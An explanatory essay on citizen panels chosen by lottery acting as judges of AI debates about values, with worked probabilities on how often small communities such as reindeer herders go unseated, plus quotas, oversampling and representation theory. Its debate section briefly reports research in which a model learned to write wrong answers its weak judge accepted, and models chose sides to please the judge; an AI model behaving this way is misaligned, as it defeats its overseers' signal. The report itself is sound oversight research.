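# Protecting small minorities when citizen panels judge AI debates about values

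## AI debates, citizen panels and small communities

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one of the answers. Researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and most of the work so far concerns questions with a right answer, such as problems in mathematics. But people may also want to ask AI systems about values, and one natural judge for those debates is a panel of citizens chosen by lottery. Political scientists call this method sortition, and citizens' assemblies already use it. If the answer mainly affects one small community, even a fair lottery may seat only one of its members, or none, and people whom the matter hardly affects will then decide it.

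### How an AI debate works

The idea of AI debate comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In their basic version, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to be as convincing as it can.

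In the running example, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge at first favours Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge did not need to know in advance that passports mattered, or to read every argument about beaches and prices. If both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best arguments, so one short debate is evidence about all the longer debates they could have had.

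AI debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test and ran one small experiment. A program acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

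Results from 2026 are encouraging but conditional. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. This gain of about two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak.

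Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with one-sided advice on code and logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Debate helped in three pairings and made no difference in two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few, and the results don't show whether the pattern holds for questions that no program can check.

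A panel is a group of people who judge a debate together, and its verdict is their collective answer, including a finding that no answer passed. People can use a verdict as a decision that settles the question the panel heard, or as a training signal, a reward that shapes how an AI system later behaves on questions no panel will see. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists moral blind spots among the errors that human judges can pass into such a signal.

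### Questions without an answer key

Suppose a regional government in the far north uses an AI system to advise it on land use, and wind turbines and reindeer herds need the same hills. The debate is about whether the system should rank winter grazing above wind power when the two conflict. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much electricity the turbines would produce, how many animals depend on the hills, and whether a herd will graze near a turbine. Debate can help with these much as it helps with mathematics. But even if the debaters agree on all the facts, the panel still has to decide how much a few hundred people's way of life should weigh against cheaper power for everybody else, and there is no answer key for that.

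Kenton and colleagues name value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, because nobody has correct answers to train on. They tested debate on mathematics because they could check the answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell had already pointed out that researchers want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, which makes it impossible to measure whether debate found the right answer. Irving and Askell advised starting with questions that experimenters can verify and working up to harder ones.

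They also saw that a partial check sometimes exists. Nobody can say for certain which job applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the applicant's name should not matter, so a verdict that changes with the name is suspect. Speaking order offers a similar test. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, with an AI model as the judge. They could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they counted how often each side won. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage, which is a fault in the procedure whatever one thinks about the dilemmas.

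Checks of this kind catch some bad verdicts but cannot identify the good one, so the choice of judges partly determines the result. Suppose that after hearing the grazing debate, 70% of town dwellers and 30% of country dwellers favour wind power. A panel of 30 town dwellers and 10 country dwellers would cast an average of 24 of its 40 votes for wind power (21 plus 3). With 10 town dwellers and 30 country dwellers, the average would be 16 (7 plus 9), so the expected verdict reverses even though the debate is the same. Unlike with a mathematics problem, one cannot say which panel is wrong.

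The judge's outlook can affect a debate before the first argument. In the same experiments, Carro and colleagues showed each model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own earlier answer, and then let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge.

Irving and Askell argued more broadly that AI researchers could not settle such matters alone. Whether debate works depends on how people reason, so they asked social scientists to study judges directly, at first in experiments where people also played the debaters. They wanted to know how well people judge without training, whether practice improves them, and whether teams do better than individuals. They expected that people and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good even if everyone had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, a condition close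 to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Yet they wrote mainly about the values of a single person because they thought this was hard enough, though they acknowledged that the group case mattered.

The 2018 proposal mentions a panel in one line, where Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge who believes whatever he or she wants to hear. This makes sense as a way to reduce error, because if each judge is right more often than not and they err independently, a majority will be right more often still. But the argument assumes that there is a right answer. There may be none when weighing grazing against electricity, and then a majority vote mostly reflects who was chosen as a judge. The problem remains in more recent work, where *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026)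 lists "plural and contested values" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

### What a citizens' assembly would bring

A citizens' assembly is a temporary body of ordinary residents who study a public question and advise on it. Organisers usually invite a random sample of households. They then select a panel from those who accept, often of 50 to 150 people, that resembles the population in age, sex, region and a few other respects. Over several days or weekends, the members hear from experts, campaigners and people with direct experience of the issue, discuss it in small groups with a facilitator, and vote or agree on recommendations. A government or parliament normally makes the final decision. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 99 citizens and a chair, recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

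Such a panel could judge an AI debate, with the two debaters doing some of the experts' and campaigners' work. An important difference would be that the judge in a standard AI debate chooses between the debaters' two answers, while assembly members can often redraft their options. For example, a group that dislikes both turbines everywhere and turbines nowhere can write a third proposal.

Nobody appears to have tried having a citizen panel judge an AI debate about values. The evidence on small communities in citizen panels comes from assemblies and juries, where people present the arguments. Experiments on AI debate have mostly used a single judge and factual questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream and with sceptical views about COVID-19, which is closer to a divided public, but the claims they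 judged were still true or false. Small panels have begun to appear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assembled groups to judge claims about science and technology. Findings from either body of evidence might not hold for a citizen panel judging a debate about values between AIs.

### Two kinds of minority

"Protecting the minority" on a panel can refer to either of two groups, which can easily be made up of different people. The affected community is the small group that would bear most of the consequences of the verdict, such as the herders in the invented case. The opinion minority is the panel members who end up on the losing side, whoever they are.

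Suppose a panel of 40 includes two reindeer herders and votes 28 to 12 for grazing over wind power. Both herders vote with the majority, and none of the 12 who wanted wind power is a herder. Now suppose the organisers had tried to protect minorities by requiring 80% for any answer to pass, which is 32 votes. Neither answer would pass, so the default for when no answer wins would apply. If that default is the system's current practice of putting electricity first, the herders lose even though 70% of the panel voted for grazing. The 80% rule would have protected the 12 people who wanted wind power, when the minority that needed protection was the herders.

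If the vote were reversed, with 28 for wind power and both herders among the other 12, the same threshold would block the answer the herders oppose. But blocking it would protect the hills only if the default outcome also protects them. Irving and Askell hoped that inaction would usually be a safe fallback when a question hinges on disagreement between people, but whether it is safe for a small community depends on what inaction leaves in place.

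Members of the affected community may also disagree with each other. One herder may want the hills untouched while another would accept turbines in return for compensation, so two people on a panel are a poor guide to how several hundred others would divide.

### Two ways of losing

A small community can lose because nobody on the panel knows its situation. Suppose herders leave some hills empty in most winters and need them only in bad years, when ice seals off their other pasture. A panel of town dwellers sees maps that show the hills as unused and votes to build wind turbines there. Some of the panelists would have voted against the turbines if they had known about the bad years.

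AI debate should in theory help here, because the debater arguing for grazing has an incentive to mention the bad winters if doing so would win. But a short debate follows one line of argument, and the debater will choose the one most likely to persuade the panel. A consideration that only a herder would recognise as decisive may never come up. It may also be missing from the AI system's training data if herders pass it on by word of mouth.

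The other way a community can lose is to be heard but outvoted. The herders on the panel explain the bad winters and everyone understands, but the vote is still 38 to 2 because the others care more about cheap power. More testimony will not change that, since the panel is not missing any information.

The vote count can look much the same whether the herders lose to an uninformed majority or an informed one, but correcting the two defeats requires different justifications. Informing the panel is compatible with majority rule. An uninformed panel has failed by its own standards, and its members would presumably want to know what they missed. Overriding an informed majority is harder to defend, because the 38 may have good reasons and a community is not right just because it is small. Anyone who wants to give the herders more than their two votes has to argue that people who bear most of a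 decision's burden should have a larger say in it.

Each device that assemblies and juries use works better against one of these defeats than the other. Reserved seats, witness testimony and oversampling, which gives a community a larger share of the panel than its share of the population, mainly address ignorance. They give the panel information it would otherwise miss, but three extra votes among 40 rarely decide the count. Other devices change the conditions for an answer to pass. A supermajority rule requires a set share of votes above one half, such as the 80% in the grazing example. A consensus rule requires every member to support the answer or agree to live with it. Separate consent goes furthest, because the affected community must also agree, by its own count, for an answer to pass. A minority report, which dissenting members publish alongside the verdict, does not change the result.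 It suits a community that was heard but outvoted, because someone on the panel has to know enough to write it.

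## How often a random draw leaves a small group out

A herder can tell the panel about the bad winters only if the lottery seats a herder. Suppose herders make up 2% of the region, 400 people among 20,000, and the organisers draw 40 names from everyone who lives there. Each draw has a 98% chance of missing the herders. For the panel to contain no herder, all 40 draws have to miss, and the chance of that is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%. In general, a group with share p of the population gets no seat on a panel of n with probability

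(1 − p)ⁿ

To get exactly one seat, the group has to win one draw and lose the other n − 1. The winning draw can be any of the n, so the probability is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For the herders this comes to 36%. Only 19% remains for two or more seats, so the panel with two herders in the earlier example was a fairly lucky draw. (The formulas ignore the fact that nobody can be drawn twice, which hardly matters unless the population is tiny.)

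The table gives the chance that a small group gets no seat, followed by the chance that it gets exactly one. Twelve is the size of a traditional trial jury, and the larger panels match real assemblies discussed below.

| Group's share of population | 12 seats | 40 seats | 78 seats | 158 seats | Seats needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% / 6% | 82% / 16% | 68% / 27% | 45% / 36% | 598 |
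| 2% | 78% / 19% | 45% / 36% | 21% / 33% | 4% / 13% | 149 |
| 5% | 54% / 34% | 13% / 27% | 2% / 8% | 0.03% / 0.3% | 59 |

The last column comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for n. For a 2% group, n is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98, which is 148.3, so the panel needs 149 seats. Dividing three by the group's share gives approximately the same result.

Few real panels are that large. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, examined data on citizen panels collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The median panel had 40 members, and three quarters had fewer than 78. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who proposed such bodies decades ago, had about a thousand members in mind, but only six panels in the database had more than 800. Spada and Peixoto worry mainly that small panels misjudge the majority. If 60% of the population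 supports a policy, support in a random group of 40 will typically fall between 45% and 75%. A random panel of that size will also have no members from a 2% group almost half the time.

### Who gets into the hat

These figures assume that organisers draw from the whole population and that everyone they draw turns up. In practice, organisers draw from a list, and Spada and Peixoto note that even official records such as electoral registers can miss immigrants, homeless people, residents of informal settlements and people who don't vote. People missing from the list have no chance of being drawn, however large the panel is.

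Most people who are invited decline. Among the 343 panels with a usable figure, the median acceptance rate was 4%, and nine in ten had a rate below 11%. These figures are rough because organisers count acceptances differently. For the United Kingdom's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people; 2,742 expressed interest, and 1,155 of those agreed to enter the pool of volunteers. The acceptance rate could be either 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

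A low acceptance rate hurts a small group only if its members refuse more often than other people. Suppose the organisers in the north send 10,000 invitations, 200 of them to herders. If 4% of the other 9,800 people accept but only 2% of the herders do, perhaps because they cannot leave their animals for several weekends, the pool will contain 392 other people and four herders. Herders then make up 1% of the pool instead of 2%, and the chance that a panel of 40 includes none of them rises from 45% to about two in three.

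Making service compulsory would help only partly. Spada and Peixoto point out that American juries still often lean towards white, older and more educated people, even though jury service is compulsory. Pollsters correct for this imbalance by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. A panel can't easily do the same, because its members expect their votes to count equally.

Organisers can adjust people's odds of selection before anyone votes. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed selecting volunteers with a probability inversely proportional to their chance of volunteering. A herder half as likely as a neighbour to accept the invitation would be twice as likely to get a seat once in the pool. Over the whole process, everyone would have nearly the same chance of serving.

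Nobody observes a person's chance of volunteering. Organisers have details only about the people who said yes, so Flanigan and colleagues estimated the chances by comparing a real pool with survey data on the general population. That works for traits such as age or education. It would probably fail for herders, since a general survey would include very few of them and might not ask about herding. Even a perfect correction would only bring the chance of a panel with no herders back down to 45%.

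### British Columbia in 2003

A real assembly with far more than 40 seats ran into this problem. In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform to review its voting system, and the assembly drew 158 members at random. The assembly's *Citizens' Assembly request approved* (2003) reports that a telephone survey by staff found one member with Aboriginal ancestry, a woman who had recently discovered her Métis roots (the Métis are a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent). The chair, Jack Blaney, thought the members were generally representative of the province but said that the membership "does not fairly represent our traditional Aboriginal communities". The government agreed to add two seats.

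If 4.4% of British Columbians were Aboriginal, a random draw of 158 people would seat seven Aboriginal members on average. The chance of seating none would be 0.08% and the chance of seating exactly one would be 0.6%, so a result this low would happen through bad luck about 0.7% of the time. If the share were only 3%, that figure would rise to about 5%.

The assembly drew its members from people who had accepted an invitation, come to a selection meeting and confirmed that they were willing and eligible to serve, rather than from the whole province. Some Aboriginal people did all of this and entered the draw but were not picked. If Aboriginal people made up 2% of the names, a draw would pick at most one of them 17% of the time, and if they made up 1%, it would do so more than half the time. The most likely explanation is therefore that so few Aboriginal people entered the draw that it could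 easily pick one or none of them by chance.

The staff learned about the gap only because they phoned the members and asked. A panel can look balanced on every trait its organisers record and still lack people with some other trait.

### Quotas and combined traits

The usual protection against a lopsided draw is a quota, a lower or upper limit on how many members come from a given group. Organisers might require exactly 20 women on a panel of 40, and between 8 and 10 people with a degree. A quota for herders would guarantee them a place, provided that some had volunteered and that the organisers had thought of them. But there are far more groups than seats, so organisers cannot reserve a seat for each one.

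Spada and Peixoto show how quickly the required panel size grows as traits are combined. If a population is divided into five equal groups each by age, income, education and region, and into two by gender, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations. A proportional panel therefore needs 1,250 members to include one person from each. If a trait shared by only a tenth of the population replaces one of the five-way divisions, the panel needs 2,500 members, because only one member in ten will have that trait. For a 1% minority, it needs 25,000. Even then, each combination that includes the minority trait would have only one representative.

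Organisers set quotas one trait at a time. Flanigan and colleagues warn that quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee that a panel will include any young women. Similarly, a panel could fill its quota for the northern district with teachers and shopkeepers and still leave out a small group that lives there.

Many panels can usually satisfy the same quotas, so organisers need a fair way to choose one. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes how the widely used algorithms do this. The software builds a list of panels that meet every quota and gives each panel a probability, so that volunteers' individual chances of selection are as equal as possible. A lottery then picks a panel using those probabilities. One version, Leximin, makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible. The chances cannot be exactly equal when the pool is unbalanced, because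 volunteers from groups that are underrepresented in the pool have to appear on more of the panels.

The weakness lies in the list, which contains only a small fraction of the valid panels. Two herders might each have a fair chance of a seat although no panel on the list includes them both. De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing 40 names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw happens to meet them all. (Doing that literally would take far too long, so their algorithm reaches the same result by counting the possible panels.)

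The researchers compared the methods on 86 real lotteries, mostly from organisations in Britain, Canada and Australia. In one test, they deleted all the quotas for a single trait, such as age, and checked how often the selected panel still met them. With the widely used algorithms, the probability of meeting the deleted quotas was often exactly zero. The new method did better, and its panels also contained about 11% more distinct combinations of traits than Leximin's.

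It treated individual volunteers less equally, however. On average across the lotteries, the unluckiest volunteer had a 3.4% chance of being chosen, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a hybrid that aims for Leximin's individual chances while spreading the probability over as many panels as possible. It kept nearly all of the extra variety, which suggests that the short list had reduced variety, rather than the pursuit of equal chances. But the hybrid is slow and produced results for only 48 of the 86 lotteries within the time allowed.

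The choice of algorithm can matter for a community without its own quota. A better algorithm removes arbitrary obstacles to seating herders, but how many are seated still depends on chance.

### Dropouts

Months can pass between selection and the first meeting, and some members never arrive. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Assos and colleagues suspect the cause is ordinary mishaps, such as childcare falling through or a shift at work, which people with less money find harder to get around.

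Dropouts matter more for a small group, because the person who leaves may be its only member on the panel. If each herder selected has a 20% chance of dropping out and no replacement is a herder, the effective share of herders falls from 2% to 1.6%. The chance that a 40-seat panel has no herders then rises from 45% to 52%. Even with a quota of one herder, the panel would end up with none in one case out of five.

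Organisers keep alternates in case panel members drop out, but must choose them before knowing who will. Some select a complete second panel. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, then pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations where the risks were known, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as having the entire pool on call. The risks are harder to estimate in practice, and their estimates matched the actual dropouts well in only one of three American assemblies. The method also restores only the quotas it is given, so if there is no quota for herders, a non-herder who matches a missing herder's age, sex and district counts as a perfect replacement.

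Guarding against dropouts also conflicts with giving volunteers equal chances of selection. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, designed an algorithm that selects a panel likely to stay balanced after dropouts and lets organisers limit how unequal volunteers' chances are. They tested it on data from six Australian assemblies. Going from nearly equal chances to no limit reduced the worst expected breach of a quota by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit. In all six cases, when they adapted the method of Assos and colleagues to select whole panels, it guaranteed some volunteers a place and gave others no chance.

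### Groups too small for one seat

Quotas protect the groups that organisers list. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) asked whether a lottery could protect every group, listed or not. They used a concept from election theory called the core, in which each group can claim a share of the seats equal to its share of the population. With 40 seats for 20,000 people, any 500 people can claim one seat and any 1,000 can claim two. A panel is in the core if no group could fill the seats it can claim with representatives whom all its members would prefer to the existing panel.

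Ebadian and Micha model people's preferences by placing everyone in an imaginary space where people with similar traits are close together. In the simplest version, people care only about their distance to the nearest panel member. In other versions, they care about the distance to the second nearest, the third nearest and so on, since someone may want several similar people on the panel.

A plain lottery cannot guarantee a panel in the core or even near it, because it will occasionally draw everyone from one part of the population. Ebadian and Micha's algorithm prevents this. It grows a circle around every person at the same speed. As soon as a circle contains 500 people not yet assigned to a constituency, the algorithm makes them a constituency with one seat, and it continues until there are 40 constituencies. It can split a person's chance between two circles to make the numbers fit. It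 then draws one member from each constituency in a way that gives everyone the same 1 in 500 chance of selection.

Every panel selected this way is within a factor of six of the core, which means that no group could use the seats it is entitled to to bring all its members more than six times closer to their representatives. Ebadian and Micha also proved that no method that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee a factor below two.

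The 400 herders get no such promise, because they are 100 people short of a claim to one seat. They could form a group of 500 with their most similar neighbours, but a neighbour might then represent them all. Ebadian and Micha's tests show how little the standard protects very small groups. The tests used British survey data with 250 traits, which was so detailed that no set of identical people exceeded 0.2% of the population. Plain lotteries for 40 seats produced none of the extreme failures in this data, because no such set was large enough to claim a seat.

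The guarantee that Flanigan and colleagues proved for their weighted lottery has a similar gap. It assumes that every group with a quota is large enough for at least one seat. It also allows each group to fall short of its proportional share by one seat for every trait that has quotas, plus a small margin. With six such traits, a group whose share is six seats could end up with none. Organisers often meet tighter quotas in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that they can.

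Ebadian and Micha's method may still help the herders. If all 400 fall into the same constituency with 100 other people, that constituency's seat will go to a herder 80% of the time, while a plain lottery has a 55% chance of picking at least one herder. This depends on herders being close together on the traits used to form constituencies. Sorting people by age, sex and education would scatter the herders across many constituencies.

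If everyone in the region is equally likely to serve, no lottery can put a herder on a 40-seat panel more than 80% of the time. Herders are 2% of the population, so they will hold 0.8 of a seat on average, and that average would be higher if more than 80% of draws included at least one herder. For a group with 0.5% of the population, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 20%. Organisers who want a herder on every panel must either enlarge the panel to at least 50 seats or give herders a better chance of selection than other residents.

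## Reserved seats and oversampling

Organisers can give herders better odds of selection than their neighbours by posting extra invitations to herding districts or, more strongly, by reserving a tenth of the seats for them. Stronger measures make it more certain that herders will be on the panel, but they also take the selection further from an equal lottery.

### From extra letters to extra seats

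Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to advise Parliament on reaching net-zero emissions, used the mildest measure. Its organisers posted 30,000 invitations and, according to The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* (2022), sent 20% of them to addresses in the lowest-income postcodes. The Centre for Dialogue at SFU, a Canadian university, notes that people in such areas are often less likely to reply. The organisers also seated 110 people, five more than the 105 in their sampling plan, and gave the extra places to groups whose members were more likely to drop out. The panel matched the population almost perfectly on the traits the organisers tracked.

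Extra letters raise a group's share of the volunteers but don't guarantee it a seat. In the earlier example, herders accepted invitations half as often as other people, so 200 letters to herders produced four volunteers. To get eight, the organisers would have to write to all 400 herders in the region. The chance of a panel with no herders would then fall from about two in three to 44%, roughly what it would have been if herders had volunteered at the same rate as everyone else.

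A minimum quota guarantees a small group seats that it would otherwise get only by chance. Ontario's citizens' assembly on electoral reform, which reported in 2007, had one member from each of 103 electoral districts. A speaker in Canada's Parliament, whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, said that the selection also assured at least one Aboriginal member. A plain draw of 103 people would miss a group that makes up 2% of the population only about one time in eight, so such a rule would seldom change the result. On a panel of 40, it would change the result almost half the time.

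British Columbia had no such rule, and added its two Aboriginal seats after the draw. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform explained in *Why did the Assembly expand to 160 members?* (2003) that the Aboriginal perspective was "glaringly absent" and that the assembly's credibility was at stake. Staff wrote to everyone who had entered the original draw and missed out. The assembly reported that the letter asked those who were Aboriginal and still interested to phone the office. Staff then drew one man and one woman from those who called. No existing member lost a place, and the new members had come through the same random invitation as everyone else. The extra seats did not over-represent Aboriginal people, since only three of the 160 members, or 1.9%, were known to have Aboriginal ancestry.

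Organisers can go further and build the panel around people whom earlier consultations missed. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2014 assembly in Vancouver's Grandview-Woodland neighbourhood, held after an official planning process had failed to recruit renters. They describe a design that reserves places for renters and offers them incentives to attend, but they think this is practical only after someone has identified a clear failure of this kind. The Conversation makes a broader case for giving extra seats to groups such as homeless people, the very poor and the chronically ill. These groups are small, and their circumstances make it hard for them to take part and be heard as equals, so they will probably need many more seats than their share of the population to be adequately represented.

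### What it costs in equal chances

Suppose the organisers reserve four of the 40 seats for herders, who then have 10% of the seats and 2% of the population. If everyone is equally willing to serve, each of the 400 herders has a 4 in 400 chance of a seat, or 1%. Each of the other 19,600 residents has a 36 in 19,600 chance, or 0.184%. A herder's chance is therefore about 5.4 times a neighbour's. In general, if a group has share p of the population and share s of the seats, the ratio is

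s(1 − p) ÷ p(1 − s)

The last column of the table shows how the extra seats could raise the chance that the panel includes at least one herder from each side. It assumes that 70% of herders oppose the turbines and 30% would accept them.

| Herders on a panel of 40 | Each herder's chance of a seat | Each other resident's chance | Ratio | Chance that both views among herders are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
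| Plain lottery (0.8 on average) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 reserved seat | 1 in 400 | 1 in 503 | 1.3 | 0% |
| 2 reserved seats | 1 in 200 | 1 in 516 | 2.6 | 42% |
| 4 reserved seats | 1 in 100 | 1 in 544 | 5.4 | 75% |
| 7 reserved seats | 1 in 57 | 1 in 594 | 10.4 | 92% |

One objection to oversampling is that people trust a lottery because it treats everyone alike. The Conversation replies that assemblies gave up strictly equal chances, with good reason, when they began to balance their panels by age, sex and education. A lottery among whoever accepts tends to favour people who are well off, partisan or confident of their abilities. But this reply only justifies bringing a group up to its share of the population. A ratio of 5.4 goes well beyond that and needs a different justification, such as herders having more at stake.

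Other residents' chance of being drawn falls only slightly, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 544. They have more reason to complain about the vote, because 2% of the population now casts 10% of the ballots.

### Extra voices without extra votes

Pollsters often oversample small groups too, but they undo the effect when they calculate the totals. They give each answer a design weight, which is inversely proportional to the respondent's chance of selection. The weight for each member of a group is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each herder's answer would get a weight of 2% ÷ 10% = 0.2, and everyone else's would get 98% ÷ 90%, or about 1.09. Together, the four herders would then count as 0.8 of a person, which is 2% of the 40 panelists.

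Suppose the panel votes 21 to 19 for grazing, with all four herders in the majority. After weighting, grazing has 19.3 votes (4 × 0.2 plus 17 × 1.09) and wind power has 20.7, so wind power wins. If the herders' account of the bad winters had persuaded three more of the other members, the vote would have been 24 to 16, or 22.6 to 17.4 after weighting, and grazing would have won. Weighting removes the herders' extra votes but keeps the votes of people they convinced.

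Weighting slightly reduces precision. By the usual formula, these 40 weighted answers are about as precise as 37 unweighted ones. Weights also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, so if the herders who volunteer differ in such traits from those who stay at home, the difference remains.

Citizens' assemblies give each member one vote. Spada and Peixoto argue that weighting those votes would require a fundamental change in what people accept as a legitimate decision, and they see the trend going the other way. Some Brazilian cities gave extra weight to the preferences of long-excluded groups when residents decided how to spend public money, but such systems are now being phased out. Those weights favoured the disadvantaged, whereas weights that corrected for oversampling would reduce the minority's influence. The organisers would have to tell a herder, whom they had sought out because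 the question affects her so much, that her vote counts for less than a fifth of her neighbour's.

Deliberative polls, such as those held in Australia and Bulgaria, are easier to weight because participants fill in confidential questionnaires instead of agreeing on a text. A panel judging an AI debate could do the same, because the two answers are fixed before it meets and it has nothing to draft. Its members could discuss the debate as equals and then cast secret ballots, which the organisers would weight as a pollster does. The organisers would have to explain the weights beforehand, but they would not have to adjust a show of hands in front of the members.

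Secrecy would also protect herders who disagree with other herders. In a 2023 conversation with Asenbaum, the political theorist Anne Phillips defended the secret ballot, arguing that people often keep quiet in public because they expect to be bullied. But with only four herders, anyone who sees both the raw count of 21 to 19 and the weighted count of 19.3 to 20.7 can work out that all four voted for grazing. The organisers could publish only the weighted count or, better, show the same debate to ten panels and combine the ballots, so that the count covers 40 herders. Spada and Peixoto consider it fairly straightforward to combine results from panels that rank the same fixed options, but much harder when each panel writes its own.

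Weighting helps a community that would lose because the panel doesn't understand it, but not one that the panel understands and still outvotes. Leaving the votes unweighted helps the outvoted community only a little. Four herders voting together can overturn the majority among the other 36 members only if those members split 19 to 17. A split of 20 to 16 would produce a tie.

### Does the person have to be a herder?

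A well-briefed outsider could also tell the panel about the bad winters. Political theorists have long argued over whether that is good enough. They call it descriptive representation when a group's representatives share its visible traits or experiences. Mansbridge (1999) gave the best-known defence of it in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, answering the title's question with "a contingent yes".

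Mansbridge separates two jobs of a representative body, aggregation and deliberation. In aggregation, members settle conflicts between interests by counting votes, and someone outside a group can represent its interests well enough. For example, a right-handed politician who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers has good reason to vote for their interests. In deliberation, members try to understand the question. Nobody can predict where the discussion will go, so members who have lived with the problem have an advantage over those who have only read about it.

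Mansbridge thinks that advantage matters most when a history of domination has left a group distrustful of outsiders, and when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning not yet fully worked out or put into words. She adds two benefits unrelated to better discussion. Seeing members of a group in office can counter an old belief that they are unfit to rule, and it can make a government more legitimate to people it once excluded. British Columbia's appeal to credibility was an argument of this last kind.

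Her case is stronger for a citizen panel than for the legislatures she wrote about. Panel members never face re-election, so herders cannot vote out a town dweller who ignores them. That removes the main reason to expect outsiders to at least vote in the herders' interest.

Phillips reached a similar conclusion in her book *The Politics of Presence* (1995), and restated it in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence* (2000). Under older theories, she argued, a parliament only had to reflect citizens' opinions. That might be enough if representatives just carried out a programme that voters had approved. But when they use their own judgment, their experience affects what they decide, so it matters if they all have similar backgrounds. Members of a citizen panel have no programme to carry out, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

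Phillips accepted that an agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests. She found it much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives, because a perspective belongs to someone in a particular position. Herding seems to involve both interests and perspectives. An expert, or an AI debater, can explain how many animals need the hills in a bad year, but it is harder to see how either could speak for a family deciding whether its children have a future in herding.

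Mansbridge herself set out the arguments of the many critics. The philosopher Will Kymlicka called the general idea of mirror representation untenable. Iris Marion Young, who favoured representation for oppressed groups, objected that you can't tell what representatives do for their constituents from how closely they resemble them. Evidence from legislatures supported the critics. Irene Diamond found in the 1970s that most women in New Hampshire's legislature did not see themselves as acting for women, and Carol Swain concluded in 1993 that more black members of Congress would not necessarily mean more representation of black people's tangible interests.

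Mansbridge conceded that representation should be judged mainly by whether it serves people's interests, so her support was contingent. Phillips also admitted that presence guarantees nothing. The share of women in Britain's House of Commons doubled to just over 18% in 1997, partly because the Labour Party took steps to select more women. When the Labour government then moved to end special benefits for single parents, it was unclear what right those women had to oppose their own party. Unlike those MPs, a herder on a panel has no party to obey, but the herder also has no duty to other herders.

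Both theorists later revised their views. In *A Contingent 'Yes' Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) was far more favourable to some quotas outside the United States, citing research on how gender quotas had worked in practice. She acknowledged that representatives alone cannot overcome entrenched racism and sexism. She also accepted an exception for treaties that give an Indigenous people a right to its own representatives. Such a treaty should prevail so long as it respects human rights, and her four conditions then hardly matter. If the herders had such a right, the organisers would have to honour it whether or not herders improved the discussion.

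### One person speaking for everyone

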